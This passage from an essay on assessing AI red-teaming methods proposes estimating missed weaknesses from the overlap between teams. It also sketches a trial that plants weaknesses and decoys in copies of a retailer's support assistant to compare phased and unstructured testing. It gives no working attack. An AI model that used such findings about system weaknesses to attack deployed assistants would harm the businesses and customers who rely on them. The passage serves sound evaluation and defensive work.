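There seems to be no published study that compares the findings of several teams assessing the same AI system with different methodologies. Some projects come close. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, national AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages. They aimed to develop a common approach to testing and to compare a model acting as judge with human evaluators, so the exercise doesn't show which methodology finds more. In the competition with 464 participants, many people attacked the same models, but they could attack however they liked. The nearest evidence on consistency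 is the CVSS study, in which experienced raters disagreed about ordinary software flaws that someone had already found and described.

If two teams assess the same system, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 weaknesses and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, its 8 findings imply a total of 20. Together the teams found 14, so about 6 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

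Estimating the total number of weaknesses from the overlap between two teams' findings assumes that the teams worked independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams that follow the same checklist will also overlap more, with the same effect. The result is best read as a rough minimum, though it is still more than a single team can provide.

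### A fair trial

In a hypothetical test, someone with no methodology to sell would plant 20 weaknesses in copies of the retailer's support assistant. Some would be ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the same order twice, and others would involve the model, the retrieved documents or several components at once. A few would work only one time in ten. The copies would also contain harmless decoys that look like weaknesses, to measure false alarms. The organisers would write a check for each weakness in advance, as Liang and colleagues did.

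In a trial, researchers would assign teams at random to a phased method or to unstructured testing. Both groups need similarly experienced testers and the same total hours, including time spent on documents. The unstructured group should have the same tools and be free to take notes or make plans, since forbidding this would make the phased method look better than it is. If the trial includes several phased methods, each needs its own group of teams.

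The number of teams matters more than the number of runs. If the share of weaknesses found varies between teams using the same method with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a trial comparing two groups needs about nine teams in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 36 teams per group. With two people per team and five days each, the smaller trial takes 180 working days of testers' time, which is expensive for a university but affordable for a government institute or a consortium of large companies.

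A STRIDE-AI report is easy to recognise, so to keep the rating blind, someone would put every finding into the same plain format. Two raters who didn't know which team or method a finding came from would then decide whether it was real. The teams would also rate their own findings. A separate group of attackers would try to exploit each planted weakness and record how much money or data they obtained from the copy of the system. Comparing the teams' ratings with these amounts would test whether the ratings predict harm, at least under laboratory conditions.

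The organisers would then give each report to engineers who had not seen the others, and every engineer would have the same number of hours to make repairs. Three months later, after a change of model, new testers would try new attacks on the repaired copies and check that genuine customers could still get their refunds. I would expect phases to help most with repairs, if they help at all, because a stated cause and a named owner are much more useful to an engineer than to a tester. The unstructured teams might find just as many weaknesses but write reports that nobody can act on.

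One artificial assistant can't represent every AI system, so the organisers should repeat the trial with at least one very different target, such as a coding agent. They should also publish the main measure and the analysis plan before the first team starts. The trial tests five claims, so a sponsor could otherwise choose whichever result looked best.

A client can run a much smaller version during an ordinary assessment. The retailer could plant five weaknesses in its staging copy, tell the testers that some exist but not what they are, and see how many appear in the report. If the testers find four, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 38% to 96%, which is too wide to rank them against another firm. If they find none, the retailer should hesitate before relying on the rest of the report. The engineer has to list the planted weaknesses and remove them all before launch.
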